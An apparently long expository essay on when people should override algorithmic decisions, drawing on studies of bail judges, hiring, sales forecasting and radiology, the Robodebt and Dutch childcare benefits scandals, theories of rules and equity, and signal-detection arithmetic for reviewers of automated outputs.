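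Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge except those whom the data showed, with at least 90 per cent probability, to be worse than the algorithm, so it is larger than the successful 10 per cent. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, gender, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

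The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. For each group, the researchers built a model that used only the algorithm's inputs to predict whom the judges would release. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it.

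Weaker judges also became stricter after a hearing about a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic facts such as race.

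The better judges ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often for the defendants they released. This may explain part of their success, since such conditions might prevent some misconduct. The study measures the results of decisions, so it can't fully separate the effect of these conditions from the judges' skill at prediction.

The judges also had little chance to discover a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Allegheny's call workers, who compensated for many wrong scores, had heard the caller and could open the original records. The bail study is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on a quick impression of a file, but weaker evidence against overrides by reviewers who can investigate.

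### Hiring managers and sales forecasters

In hiring, an organisation can observe how long a new employee stays. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers were free to hire applicants with any rating. Half of the new employees left within about three months, often after several weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about turnover.

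Employees hired with the test available stayed about 25 per cent longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6 to 7 per cent shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better employees.

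Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same location in a later month, so their time in the job can be compared more directly with that of the people chosen ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the red applicant. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 per cent longer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There was also no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, since frequent exceptions did not go with higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

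The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers considered only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful for complex jobs, or when the manager will work with the person hired.

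Human judgement has a better record in sales forecasting. Companies that make or sell thousands of products commonly use software to forecast demand, and planners then adjust the forecasts to account for information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average.

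Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often, which suggests optimism about sales.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because planners tend to make large and small adjustments for different reasons. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has something definite in mind, such as a supermarket promotion, and this resembles a broken leg. A planner who adds 4 per cent may only feel that the figure looks low. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews earlier experiments in which people saw patterns in random ups and downs and adjusted forecasts without having any extra information. In one experiment, people kept doing this even though the screen showed that it was costing them money.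 At the three manufacturers in the study, planners adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of forecasts, and it is hard to believe that so many products had special circumstances.

A company could reasonably ask planners to leave a forecast alone unless they can name an event that justifies a substantial change. Simply banning small adjustments would work less well, because planners could get around the ban by making bigger ones.

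### Testing whether experts know something extra

A reviewer can be less accurate than a system overall and still know things that would improve its predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test that can detect such knowledge, which comparing error rates will not reveal.

They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors have to decide whether to admit such patients to hospital. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points for nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and blood tests. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about.

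The test has four steps:

1. Match patients in pairs whose nine inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, so that the first patient gets the second patient's decision and the other way round.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, given what later happened to each patient.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

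If doctors have no useful information beyond the nine inputs, swapping decisions within a pair should make no difference on average, because the two patients are interchangeable. If the real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors must have been able to tell apart patients with the same inputs. Formally, this tests whether the doctor's decision and the outcome are independent once the inputs are known.

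Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42, removed errors in 2 and left the total unchanged in the other 956. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors did know something extra. Yet their decisions were correct only 55 per cent of the time, because they admitted 86 per cent of patients, many of whom turned out not to need admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 per cent of the time and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care.

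The test shows that useful information exists, but not what that information is or whether doctors should make the final decision. The result also depends on which inputs the researchers match. A better tool that included blood thinner use among its inputs might leave doctors with less to add. Close matches are also harder to find when there are many inputs, as with an image.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea to such cases by looking for groups of cases whose members a set of algorithms cannot tell apart. They compared eight algorithms with three radiologists in judging from 500 chest X-rays whether each patient had a partly or fully collapsed lung. On average the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms answered "collapsed" for 148 patients, and within this group the radiologists could partly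 distinguish those who had the condition from those who did not.

The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. From these the errors can be worked out:

| Who decides | Healthy patients called collapsed | Collapsed lungs missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithms | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 22 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 34 | 7 | 41 |

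The radiologists had real information about these patients, but letting them override the algorithms would have gained almost nothing, and with Radiologist 2 it would have done harm. The odds in this group are 106 to 42, or about 2.5 to 1, in favour of a collapsed lung. Radiologist 1 is 2.7 times as likely to answer "healthy" for a healthy patient as for one with a collapsed lung, so that answer makes "healthy" only slightly more likely than "collapsed lung". For Radiologist 2 the figure is only 1.7, so a collapsed lung remains more likely even after a "healthy" answer. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a needless follow-up, none of the three radiologists should have the power to overrule the algorithms alone.

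Alur and colleagues propose using the expert's opinion as another input. In this group, when Radiologist 1 judges an X-ray healthy, the chance of a collapsed lung falls from 72 per cent to about 49, which could be a good reason for a further examination. But the reference answers came from a vote among five other radiologists, so the three radiologists may have done well partly because radiologists tend to read X-rays in similar ways.

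### Who should be allowed to override

These studies do not settle how much discretion people should have to override a system. One view, closest to that of Dawes and colleagues, is that organisations should restrict discretion for everybody, because most people who depart from a good formula make worse decisions. The bail figures give this view limited support. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

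The argument against a general restriction is that it also limits the people who are good at overriding. In the bail study, the misconduct rate under the better group was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy is correct, and that organisations should learn from the most skilled and constrain the least skilled. Hoffman and colleagues likewise suggest limits mainly for managers who make many exceptions, and caution that limits could demoralise managers or silence some who have valuable information.

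Organisations would do better to grant discretion by skill if they could measure it, but that takes a lot of data. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, most of the estimates for individual judges in the bail study were too imprecise to rely on. Seniority cannot be used instead, because experience did not predict which judges did well. A benefits officer who makes two overrides a week will have made about a hundred after a year. If 60 of them prove right, the officer's true success rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. An organisation with few overrides per person will usually have to start with the same limits for everyone and relax them as records build up.

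Public pressure does not seem to have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct among defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behaviour.

An organisation could also restrict the grounds for overriding by requiring the reviewer to name a fact that somebody else can check and that the system does not already use. This would allow the widow's override but not one based on a claimant's appearance. It is more precise than a cap on the number of overrides, such as Virginia's. The written reasons also show which facts keep coming up. If insurance payments for damaged homes appear every month, the office should add a field for them so that officers can stop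 correcting the same mistake by hand. Some facts will always be too rare to have their own field. There are also moral reasons, independent of accuracy, to consider people individually.

Reviewers will still say of some cases that they just know. Meehl's answer to clinicians who felt surer than usual was to find out how often they were right when they felt that way. In the benefits office, each officer would record how sure they were at the time of the override, and a colleague who did not know the rating would later establish the right decision. After 200 overrides, one officer's record might look like this:

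| Officer's confidence | Overrides | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Sure | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Certain | 20 | 19 | 95% |

When this officer is "certain", their judgement is reliable enough that the office could let the override take effect at once. When they are "fairly sure", they are wrong more often than right, so the override should lead to a telephone call or a second opinion. Another officer might be right 60 per cent of the time at every level of confidence, in which case their confidence doesn't help the office judge which overrides are right. The office would need to keep checking a sample after it changed the rules, because officers who learn that "certain" overrides go through unquestioned have a reason to feel certain more often.

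## How uniform rules lose the details of a case

An officer can override a wrong output only after learning the fact that makes it wrong. Many such facts are missing from the file by the time anyone opens it, because a system that applies the same rules to every claim needs every claim in the same format.

### The path of one claim

A hotel cook applies to the benefits office for help with his rent. His brother lost his job in November and has slept on the cook's sofa since, rent-free. The rent is 950 euros, about 200 more than similar flats elsewhere in town, because the cook moved next to the clinic where his daughter has dialysis three times a week. In the summer he left two of the office's letters unanswered while staying with her in hospital.

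The online form has fields for the rent, the cook's income and the number of adults in the home, followed by a box for comments. The cook enters his figures and writes "my brother is staying, no work" in the box. He doesn't mention the clinic, because the form has no question about why he moved.

The software then sorts the entries into categories. The brother becomes an "additional adult", who under the system's rules contributes to the rent. The 950 euros become "rent above local level", and the unanswered letters become "failure to cooperate". Each category adds points for the risk that the claim is invalid: 20 for the adult, 15 for the rent and 30 for the letters. The total is 65, and the system proposes refusing any claim that scores above 60. The officer's screen shows the proposed refusal and the number 65.

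| Step | What drops out | How an officer could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| From circumstances to form | The clinic and the stay in hospital | Only by asking the cook |
| From form to categories | The brother's lack of income | By reading the comments, if the office keeps them |
| From categories to score | How much each category counted | By opening the list of points, if the system stores it |
| From score to screen | The rent, the letters and the rest of the file | By opening the file |

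Any one of the three explanations would bring the total below 60. The brother's is the easiest to find, because opening the comments takes only a minute. The clinic is much harder to find, because nothing in the file gives an officer a reason to ask, and an officer with nine minutes per claim cannot phone everybody.

A form's omissions depend on what its designers were looking for. According to Saxena and colleagues, algorithms in child welfare have traditionally used a narrow set of measures of risk and need, and do not account for a family's social support. A form may therefore have no field for a grandmother next door who takes the children every weekend. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of fieldwork at an agency, describes caseworkers who have to collect the information the algorithms need and then do extra "repair work" when the algorithms work badly.

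Better statistics cannot make up for a missing fact. Suppose 100 claims have the same entries as the cook's, and in 85 of them the additional adult helps with the rent. A rule that uses only those entries has to treat all 100 alike. It makes the fewest errors by presuming a contribution, which is wrong for the other 15. A more powerful model using the same entries would get the same 15 wrong. To avoid these errors, the office would have to ask whether the other adult pays.

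*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this kind in the records of more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age and earlier warrants) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best tree. About 18 per cent of the decisions fit none of the trees. The researchers read the court papers for 100 of these, and every one involved an error on a form, information from outside the county or a detail that the data did not include.

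The data recorded two of the cases as the same class of family assault. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first was granted release without an upfront payment. The researchers relied on the magistrates' own written reasons, so the sample shows which facts magistrates cited that were missing from the data, but not whether those facts justified the decisions.

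### Rules, exceptions and equity

Adding questions to the form would help the cook, but no list of questions would remove the problem. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule-maker has a purpose and bases the rule on a feature that usually goes with that purpose. In Schauer's example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a guide dog that would annoy nobody. It is also *under-inclusive* because it lets in a customer with a screeching parrot.

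The office's savings limit has both faults. It is meant to direct money to people who cannot pay their rent. It excludes the widow whose 60,000 euros will rebuild her house, and admits a student with an empty bank account whose parents would happily pay. The exemption for rebuilding money lets the widow qualify, but it is itself a general rule, so it also covers a claimant who is rebuilding one house but could easily live in another he owns.

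Officers could avoid both faults by ignoring the limit whenever it failed to serve its purpose, but Schauer argues that they would then be deciding each claim directly by that purpose and no longer following a rule. The office would lose whatever it had hoped to gain from having a rule, so anyone who wants those gains has to accept some wrong results.

Aristotle proposed a remedy in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he wrote, but on some matters no general rule is right in every case. Equity corrects the law in such cases by deciding as the lawmaker would have if they had known of the case. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, takes a similar view in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). It holds that legal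 certainty does not require authorities to apply rules so inflexibly that they cannot consider humanity and fairness.

Equity in this sense needs somebody who learns the facts, understands the purpose of the rule and has the authority to depart from it.

### From officials to system designers

In public services, that person has often been a junior official. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare workers *street-level bureaucrats*, first in a 1969 paper and later in a book. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy. If the police never stop drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the posted one. Officials need this discretion because no set of instructions covers every situation they meet. Lipsky also described how officials with too many clients fall back on routines and shortcuts.

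In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had moved this discretion elsewhere. They studied the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. At first, officials decided cases themselves. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they fill in fields and software largely determines the result. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, officials no longer handle individual cases. The staff who remain build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

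Discretion then belongs mainly to the people who translate the law into software. In the cook's case, a designer had to decide what "additional adult" would mean and chose to presume that every such person pays. The designer made this choice without meeting any of the claimants, and it applies to all 10,000 claims a month, whereas an officer who made the same assumption would affect only the claims that officer handled.

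Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, add that officials and algorithms differ in when a rule can be refined. An official who meets an unfamiliar case can reconsider what the rule is for and refine it before deciding. An algorithm applies a boundary already fixed by its developers or its training data. The developers can revise that boundary only after the algorithm has decided, and often only after somebody has complained.

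Facebook began allowing breastfeeding photographs after mothers protested in 2008 about their removal. Its moderators then came across pictures in which the baby was not feeding, or the child was much older, and had to discuss what the rule should allow before ruling on them. The software that later took over nudity detection classified such pictures according to its training, without such discussion.

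YouTube's software for checking whether videos were suitable for advertising labelled some videos by transgender people as sexually explicit, so their makers earned nothing from them. When some makers removed the word "transgender" from the title and changed nothing else, their videos earned money normally. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that such a system can make hundreds of thousands of decisions before it receives any correction. They doubt that more training data would solve the problem, because some combinations of characteristics are so rare that ten times as much data might add only one more example.

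Their argument is about what officials can do, but an exhausted officer may apply a rule as mechanically as any program. It also fits fixed rules and trained classifiers better than newer AI. An office could give a large language model its guidance, the cook's comments and the purpose of the rule, and have it reason about the brother before proposing a decision. That would remove some of the delay. The model would still lack the information about the clinic unless someone asked the cook, and the office would have to decide whether to allow it to depart from a rule.

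### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated attempt to recover overpaid benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and continued in various versions for about four years. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the employers' reports held by the tax office might give only a total for the year.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's earnings for the year equally between the fortnights and compared this average with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

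Suppose a woman works full-time for 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each, or A$26,000 in total. In the other 13 she has no work, correctly reports no income and receives benefit. The system averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each, so it counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each fortnight she did not work.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435, even though the recipient owes nothing.

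The calculation would have worked if her employer had reported the right dates, because the system averaged earnings over whatever period the employer stated. But employers only had to state the financial year. Even correct dates would not have helped somebody whose hours changed from week to week. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

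The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compares the scheme with earlier practice. It appears in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records, so they could recover the fortnightly amounts that the annual total did not show.

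Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal staff involvement. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Those who had moved and never received the letter had their income averaged anyway. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, without being warned that the system would use their answer to calculate a debt.

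Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. Human review would have helped only if someone had obtained the pay records, because the arithmetic itself was correct (26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000).

More careful review of individual cases would not have fixed the basic fault either, because averaging was unlawful as a general method. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be inconsistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated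 the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. The government kept relying solely on averaging until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke the law. It later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money it had collected. Murray and colleagues put the cost of the failure at A$565 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Robodebt the decisive facts were missing from the data, but in the Dutch childcare benefits affair officials could know that a parent had made only a small mistake and still demand all the money back.

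Under a 2005 law, Dutch parents received an advance towards the cost of childcare and had to pay the rest themselves. The tax authority ran the scheme and checked most claims only after paying. Under what officials called the "all or nothing" approach, it demanded the whole year's allowance back from parents who could not prove the hours of care they had used or their own contribution, even if they had acted in good faith.

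For example, a family might have childcare costs of 12,000 euros, covered by an allowance of 9,600 and a contribution of 2,400 from the parents, who can prove that they paid 2,100. A proportionate calculation would treat this as their 20 per cent share of 10,500 euros in costs. They would then be entitled to an allowance of 8,400 and have to repay 1,200. Under "all or nothing" they would have to repay all 9,600. According to the Venice Commission, some families had to repay around 30,000 euros a year for several years. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the authorities accused thousands of families of fraud and that lives were ruined.

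Software contributed from 2011, when a self-learning risk model began selecting suspicious applications for checks, with citizenship as one of its indicators. Officials also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019. The parliamentary inquiry reported that 94 per cent of these labels were unjustified. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason, so some of the people counted may have done something wrong.

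In the Netherlands, the government's legal advisers at the Council of State warned against passing the law without a *hardship clause*, which lets officials depart from a rule when its effect would be unreasonably harsh. The Council for the Judiciary objected that such a clause might lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a clause that covered only the effects of the limit on assets, and extended it in 2020.

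Officials and judges had more room for equity under the law than they used. The Venice Commission accepts that the law's lack of discretion was arguably the root cause, but concludes that the authorities chose the "all or nothing" reading when others were possible. The highest administrative court upheld that reading for years, then applied the principle of proportionality in October 2019, before Parliament had amended the law.

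### The case for uniform rules

Averaging and "all or nothing" were bad rules, but their failure does not show that officials should decide each case as they see fit. When officials have wide discretion, the result can depend on which official decides the case. Manchanda and colleagues compared similar bail cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same decision 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers had already removed decisions that did not fit a magistrate's usual pattern, which would make each magistrate look more consistent. Even so, much of the variation seems to be *noise*, meaning differences between judgements of similar cases that nothing about the cases justifies.

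Discretion can also favour people who know how to use it. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite evidence that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so an office that grants them only on request may help men more often, even if no officer intends it. A fixed rule at least gives claimants the same result whether or not they ask for an exception.

Rules also let people plan. A published savings limit lets a claimant check, before signing a lease, whether the office will help. According to the Venice Commission, the European Court of Human Rights has warned that giving the executive too much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. A bad rule is also easier to correct than officers' bad habits. If the office drops the presumption that every additional adult pays rent, the change applies to all future claims at once, whereas ten officers with their own views would each have to be persuaded. CDOTrends'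 *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that even the Robodebt inquiry accepted that automated systems can make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent.

But treating identical records the same way can be unequal treatment. The office handles the cook exactly as it handles a tenant with a paying lodger because their households, though different, look identical on the form.

### Individual justice

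Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. This argument for human judgement does not depend on people making fewer errors than automated systems, which they often fail to do when they override them.

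When the pandemic stopped school examinations in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that standardised grades according to each school's past results. The EDPS reports that about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Teachers' predictions can be generous, so many of the lower grades may have been closer to what the students would have earned. An outstanding student at a school with a poor record could still reasonably complain that the grade reflected other people's work. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, makes a similar complaint about predictions in criminal justice, arguing that they infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual even if they are made fairer or more accurate.

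People may not be able to deliver individual justice in the literal sense. Experienced officers recognise a case by comparing it with others they have seen, and a judge who ignored all earlier cases would be alarming. Individual justice is more convincing as a demand on procedure. Before deciding against the cook, someone should be willing to hear a fact that nobody planned for, consider whether it matters given the rule's purpose, and take responsibility for the decision. An officer with enough time and authority can do all three, but one who merely signs the decision adds no individual justice. The law does not settle how much of this a claimant can demand. Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the emerging right.

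### Hardship clauses and written reasons

Offices can apply uniform rules to most cases and still allow exceptions, most directly through a hardship clause. The Venice Commission says fear of appeals is not a reason to leave out such a clause, but accepts that a very general one can produce very many cases and leave judges to make policy. It recommends fitting each clause to the law in question.

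For the cook, a narrow clause might say that the office will not presume a contribution from a relative who has no income and has stayed for less than six months. Officers could apply this consistently, but it would stop protecting him in the seventh month. A broader clause, covering any case in which the presumption would be clearly unreasonable, would still protect him then, but officers would disagree more often about when it applied. Handling exceptions need not take much staff time. If 100 of the 10,000 claimants each month asked for an exception and each request took 45 minutes, the work would fill 75 hours, or ten of the office's 200 working days.

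A hardship clause helps only people whose circumstances come to an officer's attention, and the cook cannot tell an officer that his brother is the problem because he does not know it. The clause also only softens the effect of a correct decision, whereas the woman with the Robodebt demand needed someone to discover that the debt did not exist.

Giving reasons partly addresses both weaknesses. According to UTS (2023), the Robodebt letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether a debt was wrong and had great difficulty challenging it. A letter telling the cook only that his claim scored 65 would not help him either. It should tell him that the office assumed his brother pays part of the rent, counted his own rent as high for the area and treated two unanswered letters as a refusal to cooperate. He could then correct or explain all three. Alkhatib and Bernstein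 suggest also showing people anonymous cases that the system considered similar to theirs, so that they can point out how their own case differs.

The Royal Commission recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them. Review does little if it applies the same rule again. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) criticises newer Australian programmes in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. Someone who is ill, or who never receives the letter, will not contest a decision, however clearly it is explained. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Australian reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

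Officers should also write down their reasons for exceptions. If an officer records that the cook's brother has no income and explains why the presumption should not apply, a colleague who meets a similar household next month can follow the same reasoning or explain why that case is different. Courts build up case law similarly. Writing reasons down takes time, and some officers will copy the same sentence into every file, but it allows officers to treat similar claimants consistently.

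## Judging whether an output can be relied on

A hardship clause and written reasons can help the cook only if somebody doubts the refusal. Officers can't doubt every output, because 9,800 of the 10,000 each month are correct. They have to judge which outputs to rely on from incomplete files, and they can trust the system too much or too little.

### Sensitivity and threshold

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use *signal detection theory* to analyse how people judge whether an output is wrong. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's *sensitivity*, meaning how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from their *response threshold*, meaning how much evidence of an error they need before they treat an output as wrong.

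An officer in the benefits office might feel some degree of suspicion about every file. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the cook's wrong refusal may look normal and a correct refusal may look odd. An officer who acts on less suspicion will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms, the officer needs better evidence or more skill at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

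Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of a normal distribution. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. If *d′* is 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

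The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the formula with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84 per cent of the old faces (the hit rate) and wrongly reports having seen 16 per cent of the new ones (the false alarm rate). Another has a hit rate of 98 per cent and a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. The first person answers 84 per cent of the questions correctly and the second 74 per cent, but *d′* is about 2 for both. They can tell old faces from new ones about equally well, and the second person is readier to say yes.

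The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, which may not be true of benefits claims. It also gives no value when a reviewer has caught every error or raised no false alarms, which can easily happen in a short test.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the system refuses 30 per cent of single parents and 20 per cent of couples. An officer who thinks the two rates should be equal will report an error. A colleague who thinks only eligibility matters will first ask how many in each group were eligible. Because their standards differ, each may count the other's hits as false alarms.

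### Why a more accurate system needs a more accurate reviewer

An officer who catches 70 per cent of wrong outputs can still make results worse overall by overturning 10 per cent of correct ones. If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims, this officer leaves 60 of them in place and adds 980 new ones. The total of 1,040 is more than five times what the system would have produced alone.

The benefits office's limit of *h*/49 for the false alarm rate, where *h* is the hit rate, applies only to a system that gets 2 per cent of its outputs wrong. If the share of wrong outputs is *p*, review removes *p* × *h* errors per claim on average and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*, so the false alarm rate *f* has to satisfy

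*f* < *h* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

This officer's break-even false alarm rate is 0.7 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.4 per cent, and their actual rate is seven times as high.

The more accurate the system, the lower the break-even rate. For a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors, it changes as follows:

| System's error rate | Break-even false alarm rate | Sensitivity needed (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 1.5 |
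| 5% | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 3.2 |

The officer's *d′* is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8. If the system got one claim in five wrong, their review would cut the number of errors from 2,000 to 1,400. If the developers then reduced the system's error rate to 2 per cent and the officer worked in the same way, the review would introduce more errors than it corrected, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

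The officer could respond by demanding stronger evidence before overriding. With *d′* still at 1.8, a stricter threshold would give these results:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 60 | 980 | 1,040 |
| 2% | 40% | 120 | 196 | 316 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 156 | 49 | 205 |
| 0.11% | 11% | 179 | 11 | 190 |

The last row shows the best result this officer can achieve. At that threshold, they override only if the file is at least 49 times as typical of a wrong output as of a correct one, which matches the 49 to 1 odds that any output is right. The officer's review then prevents only ten errors a month. An officer with a *d′* of 3, perhaps because the screen shows the original payslips, could reduce the total to about 109.

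The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did for Jones's treatment. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for calculating the best threshold. If leaving an error in place were ten times as bad as creating one, the officer with a *d′* of 1.8 should lower their threshold until they caught about half of the 200 errors, even though this would create about 370 new ones.

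These figures also assume that the officer overrides every output they doubt. If they phoned the claimant instead, a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would mean 1,120 calls a month. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 25 of the office's 200 working days. If every call showed whether the output was right, the officer would correct 140 errors without creating new ones.

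An office can't easily find out how good its reviewers are. If they catch 70 per cent of wrong outputs, the office needs about 80 outputs known to be wrong to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, and would have to re-examine about 4,000 claims to find them. Experimenters avoid this problem by making the system wrong far more often than it would be in practice, but this also removes the effect that the rarity of errors has on reviewers' attention.

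### Following a wrong output

The mammogram experiment cited by the EDPS, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, is one of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias. The researchers wrote the suggested ratings, but the radiologists thought they came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

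Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The difference between the columns may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

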